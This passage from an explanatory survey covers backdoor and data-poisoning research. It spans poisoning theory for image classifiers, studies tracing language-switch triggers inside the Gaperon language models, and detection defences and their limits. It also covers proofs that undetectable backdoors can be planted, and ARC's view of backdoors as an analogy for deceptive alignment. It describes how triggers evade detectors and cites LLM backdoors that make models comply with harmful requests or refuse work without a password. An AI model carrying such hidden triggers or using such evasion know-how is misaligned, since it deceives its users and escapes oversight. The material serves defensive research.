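*The Eminence in Shadow* explains why a few poisoned pictures can be enough by looking at the region between classes. Each class forms a cluster around its average in the features from a network's next-to-last layer. Few clean pictures lie midway between two clusters, so a few poisoned pictures there can move the boundary without affecting many clean ones. This resembles Wang, Kundu and colleagues' result that a trigger should move inputs to where clean data are rare, but it applies to the network's features rather than to pixels.

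The attacker computes one faint pattern that gives every picture nearly the same features. The paper argues that these features end up between the classes, so k poisoned pictures are enough to assign the target label to all of that region except a share that shrinks like e^(−k). The argument assumes that poisoning changes the weights only slightly. The paper estimates this change with influence functions, which use the gradient and curvature of the loss to approximate the effect of a few extra examples. Cinà and colleagues' slope, which relies on a similar approximation, predicted attack success poorly in deep networks.

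With five poisoned pictures among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on ResNet-18. It also succeeded 92.7% of the time on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, when the attacker knew neither the network nor its data. But these success rates are reported without a clean network's results for comparison. If a trigger gives all pictures nearly the same features, a clean network will tend to give them all the same label, and the poisoned pictures only have to change which label that is. Poisoning may therefore need to change the network less in this attack than in one with an arbitrary patch.

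The effect on clean accuracy doesn't always fit the argument. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, ResNet-18's clean accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower when 0.01% of the pictures were poisoned. If so little poison caused the drop, the weights must have changed more than the argument allows.

### Inside a language model

Researchers can trace a backdoor in a language model from the trigger to the output. Gaperon is a family of French-English models whose developers added harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. In 2026, one team of five researchers published two studies of these models.

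In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information about the trigger. Attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers gave a model a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If this made the French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method to find the heads that encode language, this time comparing French text with English text, without the trigger. They then compared the ten strongest heads from each test.

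The **Jaccard index** of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members in the two sets combined. Two sets of ten heads that share five contain 15 different heads, so their index is 5/15 = 0.33. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the triggers take over components the model already uses to choose its output language.

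Some of this overlap is expected because both tests pick out heads that make French words more likely. A head near the output could appear in both lists regardless of how the trigger's signal reached it. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had almost no effect on French text in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it.

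*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, May 2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token's position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last layer, where a block of ordinary neurons converts it into a higher probability of French words. That block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

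The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's internal state at each layer. The classifiers identified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. After the trigger, they classified the state as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. Yet replacing the internal state at the last position, at any layer, removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the state must have carried the trigger's signal in a form the classifiers did not detect.

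Kulumba and colleagues' measurements don't fully support their description of this signal as perpendicular to the model's direction for language, because the French-English direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden. The finding that the classifiers miss the signal does not depend on that description.

Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. The signal can travel separately through the middle layers and then reach components that also handle ordinary French. For the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. But in the May study's account, attention in those layers plays no major role, and other neurons carry out most of the final step. The shared heads may add to the preference for French without being necessary for it, which would also explain why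 disabling them had so little effect.

If this account is correct, poisoning only has to connect a trigger detector to the model's existing ability to write French. That might be one reason a language switch takes much less poison than teaching an agent to run an unfamiliar command. Neither study tested this explanation, and both cover only language switching in a single model family.

### Which predictions have deep networks confirmed?

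A theory gains strong support when it predicts a ranking or a number that experiments on deep networks then confirm. A resemblance between the theory and a network's behavior is weaker evidence, because something else could have caused that behavior.

| Prediction from a simple model | Result in deep networks | How strong is the support? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers work best along low-variance directions | ResNet-18 showed this across 20 directions | Direct, but from one pair of classes |
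| Feature learning lets a weaker trigger work | A network trained in both regimes showed this | Direct for the direction of the effect, not for its size |
| Networks learn the trigger before the classes | Loss usually falls faster on poisoned pictures | Direct, with exceptions for the plain patch |
| A training trigger can be too strong | ResNet-18's success rate peaked and then fell | Similar curve, cause untested |
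| The trigger uses a direction that clean data leave free | Angles of 61° to 79° for most image attacks, and a hidden signal in a language model | Similar pattern only |

The confirmed predictions are all qualitative. The theories' numerical predictions match experiments much less closely, as with the kernel's prediction for a single poisoned picture. Flynn and colleagues' formulas closely matched logistic regression on real pictures, but nobody has shown a comparable match for a deep network.

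## Can a backdoor be detected in principle?

To succeed, an attacker needs a high success rate, good clean accuracy and an owner who keeps using the model. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that an owner who detects a backdoor will examine the model closely, retrain it or throw it away. An attack that owners always detect therefore fails, even if it works on every triggered input.

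Lukas and Kerschbaum found that poisoning more examples makes a backdoor easier to detect, but poisoning fewer makes it easier to remove by repairing the model, even if nobody has detected it. Their defences stopped every poisoning attack they tested on CIFAR-10. These defences required trusted pictures amounting to 1% of the training data and reduced the model's accuracy by at most 2%.

Such tests cover only attacks that somebody has tried. Whether detection is possible in principle depends on what the attacker can do and on whether the defender examines the training data, the finished model or the inputs it later receives.

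### Outliers among the features

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a way to search the training data for poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the features that a late layer computes for all examples with the same label. The defender then finds the direction in which these features vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

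The theorem behind this method concerns the distance between two groups. Suppose the attacker has poisoned a share π of the examples with a given label, and neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a variance above σ² in any direction. The method can separate the groups if

(distance between their centres)² ≥ 6σ²/π.

Some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance then has less than a fraction π of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction π of the poisoned examples below it. The centres have to be 11 standard deviations apart when π = 5%, and 35 when π = 0.5%. The poisoned group increases the variance along the line between the centres by π(1 − π) times the squared distance between them. If this increase is large enough compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance must point roughly along that line.

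Seddik and Seddik's model shows how an attack can fall outside the guarantee. With 1% of the source class poisoned, an attack on their linear learner needs a trigger of strength 25.1 to succeed 90% of the time. If the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, the centres are about 25.3 standard deviations apart, just above the 24.6 that the theorem requires. With feature learning, a strength of 7.7 is enough, and the distance falls to 8.3. Detection may still be possible at that distance, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

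Tran and colleagues found that the method failed on raw pixels because the pictures varied too much. They suggest that it worked on learned features because training amplifies the trigger, which strongly predicts the label. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In their main experiments, the attacks succeeded 74% to 99.9% of the time. After they removed suspected pictures and retrained the network, the success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The weakest attack left the faintest signature, and 57 of its 250 poisoned pictures escaped removal, but they were too few to keep the backdoor working.

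The method fails if the poisoned features lie close to the clean ones. Saha and colleagues found this overlap when they tested the defence against their hidden-trigger attack, using sets of 800 pictures that included 100 poisoned ones. They specified which class to search and set the defence to flag 135 pictures, but for most pairs of classes it flagged no poisoned ones. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

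### Training against every allowed trigger

Manoj and Blum consider a learner who knows which triggers the attacker could use, but not which one the attacker chose. This learner counts an example as an error if the classifier's prediction differs from the example's label with at least one allowed trigger, or with no trigger. The robust loss is the share of examples counted as errors, and minimising it is a form of adversarial training.

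Poisoned data make this loss hard to reduce. To fit a clean picture of a seven robustly, the classifier must label the same picture with a white square "7", but to fit a poisoned one, it must label it "0". In the three-dimensional example of an unused direction, suppose the attacker has poisoned 100 of 10,000 training examples. The backdoored rule (1, 0, −3) fits all of them, but its robust loss is nearly 50%, because the trigger changes its answer on every clean positive input. The true rule (1, 0, 0) gets only the poisoned examples wrong, so its robust loss is 1%. Robust training therefore selects the true rule, and the remaining 1% is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

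Theorem 14 generalises this. With enough data, the learner will very probably either obtain a classifier that hardly any allowed trigger can fool or reject the training set as corrupted. The theorem requires the robust loss to have finite VC dimension and the learner to be able to minimise it, which may take an unrealistic amount of computation. In a small trial on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the poison fraction, as expected. Manoj and Blum left open how well the method works in deep learning.

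Their next two theorems connect removing poisoned examples with learning a robust model. According to Theorem 17, if an algorithm can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean examples, the learner can train a robust classifier on what remains. This holds when poison makes up at most a third of the original training set. Theorem 18 gives the converse when poison makes up at most a sixth, provided the robust learner can tolerate twice the actual fraction. Intuitively, a robust classifier's predictions differ from the false labels, so comparing the two can help find the poisoned examples.

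The two problems are therefore statistically equivalent, in the sense that with enough data, a solution to one gives a solution to the other. They are also equivalent in computing time if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as it can with linear classifiers and suitable sets of small additive triggers. A defence that never explicitly removes examples still has to solve a problem about as hard as removing them.

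All three theorems assume that the learner knows the set of possible triggers. A defender who lists every small black-and-white patch would still miss a slight warp of the whole picture. Adding every possible change to the list doesn't help, because some changes turn a picture of a seven into a picture of a zero, and no classifier should ignore those.

### A hat on a cat

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to label other pictures "cat" when they contained a hat. The same kind of data could arise without an attack if people often photographed cats in hats.

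Some features work like triggers without any poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Comparing the classifier with a clean model would show that this isn't a backdoor, but a defender who has only the suspect data has no clean model.

Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe where the common ones fail:

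| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's features | Attacks designed to make the features overlap |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Clean-label attacks |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Real data in which rare features matter |

They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when k training examples have it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such example. A successful backdoor raises g from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large for some k. If another feature present in as many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to suspect the weaker one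 instead.

The researchers prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger is stronger than every other such feature by a wide enough margin. The proof also assumes a good linear approximation of how each training example affects the model's outputs. To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. The exact problem is too hard to solve at this size, so they used an approximate search and removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, or 20% in one case.

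When 1.5% of the training set was poisoned, the defence raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 20% to 85%, compared with 31% after spectral signatures. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered pictures was at least 83% after the defence, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence did slightly better on six of the eight attacks but let much of one clean-label attack through.

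The new assumption failed in one test with 5% poison. Each network trained on half of the data, which already contained enough poisoned examples for a complete backdoor, so adding one more made little difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on only 30% of the data made the assumption hold again. A more basic limitation is that a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. The method would remove the examples with that feature, which might be the only pictures of a rare breed of dog.

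### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

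They call a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm with a realistic running time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. They prove two main results:

- **If the bank can only query the classifier:** assuming that secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier. No efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the new classifier differs from the original.
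- **If the bank also has the weights and the training data:** assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe, the company can still hide a backdoor in classifiers built on random features. It runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The second result covers two simple kinds of model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. Neither result covers an attacker who can only poison data. The researchers cite the work on spectral signatures and suggest that poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

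The bank can still protect itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the algorithm correctly. It could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's alterations are. Further training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

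### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task. Instead of judging a model as a whole, the defender has to decide whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game with two-class models:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original model from a given family.
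2. Chance picks the trigger, which is a single input from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model from the same family. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the family's VC dimension. Linear classifiers on 28 × 28 pictures have a VC dimension of 785, so ε has to be well below 1/785, or about 0.13%.

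The winning strategy adapts the voting argument of Hanneke and colleagues. Suppose ε is one in a million. The defender labels 78,500 random pictures with the suspect model and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. A good prediction method is wrong at most 1% of the time on average, and the sample has about an 8% chance of including a picture whose label the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect model's label for the input.

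The defence depends on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it would take two models that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. Real attackers do choose their triggers, often picking ones that never occur in normal data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the researchers did this work, studies backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cautions that the voting strategy probably wouldn't transfer to deceptive alignment, where the trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning.

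Even in this game, a defender with realistic computing time can lose. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can defeat every efficient defender if the family includes all logical circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The backdoored circuit differs from the original only on the trigger. However, an efficient defence exists for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn, and for some others. For moderately large decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender can check an input for the trigger in no more time than it takes to run the tree once.

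### A strong effect with a faint trace

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) shows how an ordinary poisoning attack can escape one test, which measures how sharply a model's loss curves as an input changes in different directions. A strong backdoor makes the model sensitive to the trigger, so the direction of greatest curvature can reveal the trigger's pattern.

For kernel regression with a tight cluster of poisoned examples, Granziol derives the law

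curvature spike = R × (effect of the attack)²,

where the effect is the change in the model's output on a triggered input. Halving the effect cuts the spike to a quarter, so a moderately effective attack can stay below the curvature that clean data produce anyway. In a linear model R is a constant of ordinary size, which leaves the attacker little room to hide. For the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), R equals r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples.

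Suppose ℓ = 1 and the attack changes the output by 0.5 at the centre of the poisoned cluster. At r = 1 the effect is 0.30 and the spike is 0.092. At r = 0.1 the effect rises to 0.50, while the spike falls to 0.0025. The spike falls because the test measures the squared slope of the model's output, and the poison creates a smooth hill whose slope is close to zero near the top.

Deep networks showed a similar lag on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the poison fraction rose, the attack became effective before the trigger appeared in the direction of greatest curvature. Granziol also found that images with the trigger lay close to the centre of the target class in the last layer's features. Tran and colleagues had relied on a wide gap between poisoned and clean features, but they measured it in an earlier layer, which may explain the difference. Nguyen and Tran's warping trigger is hard for people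 to see, but it was easier to detect by curvature than a patch trigger.

Granziol also tried to weaken backdoors by penalising this sensitivity during training, which reduces the model's capacity to fit data. In one test with 2% poison, making the penalty ten times as strong cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 7% and clean accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long under the stronger penalty brought clean accuracy back to 79% but also raised the attack's success rate to 71%. This weakens the paper's claim to have produced networks immune to poisoning.

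### Shared features in language models

If different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model, a defender could learn from known ones to recognise others. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such similarities in six language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list.

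Researchers compared clean and backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same triggered prompts. The three backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse to work without a password, or print a fixed threatening sentence. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of these backdoors. Any fine-tuning might change some features, so the researchers also tested whether these five affected backdoor behaviour. A different backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one of the five features reduced that backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another produced its behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger.

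Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a detector on the harmful-request backdoor alone and applied it to the others. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The detector had therefore learned something general, but even an AUROC of 0.8 would mean many false alarms if triggers were rare. The shared features had less influence on a backdoor they had created by editing weights. They did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid these features.

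### Why known attacks still get caught

According to the impossibility theorems, some backdoors escape every efficient test, while experiments show that particular tests catch particular backdoors. These results are compatible, just as secure encryption can exist even though people have broken many of the ciphers in actual use. The attacker in a proof designs the backdoor to be as hard to find as possible, whereas Gu and colleagues put a sticker on a stop sign and relied on ordinary training to create the backdoor. Ordinary training isn't designed to conceal what a network learns, and it often leaves traces such as unusual features.

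The attackers also have different powers. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the random numbers used in training, and Christiano and colleagues' attacker can choose any model in the family. Someone who only posts doctored pictures online can do neither. Lukas and Kerschbaum found experimentally that attackers who controlled the weights could make backdoors that were harder to detect and harder to remove than those made by attackers who only poisoned data. An attacker limited to poisoning data can still, without cryptography, use a trigger that looks like a natural feature, such as the hat.

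Defenders may also have information that the proofs assume they lack. ARC points out that its own undetectable backdoor would be easy to find with the attacker's secret key. Developers who train their own models don't have such a key, but unlike customers who receive only the finished weights, they can record the whole training process and use the record as evidence.
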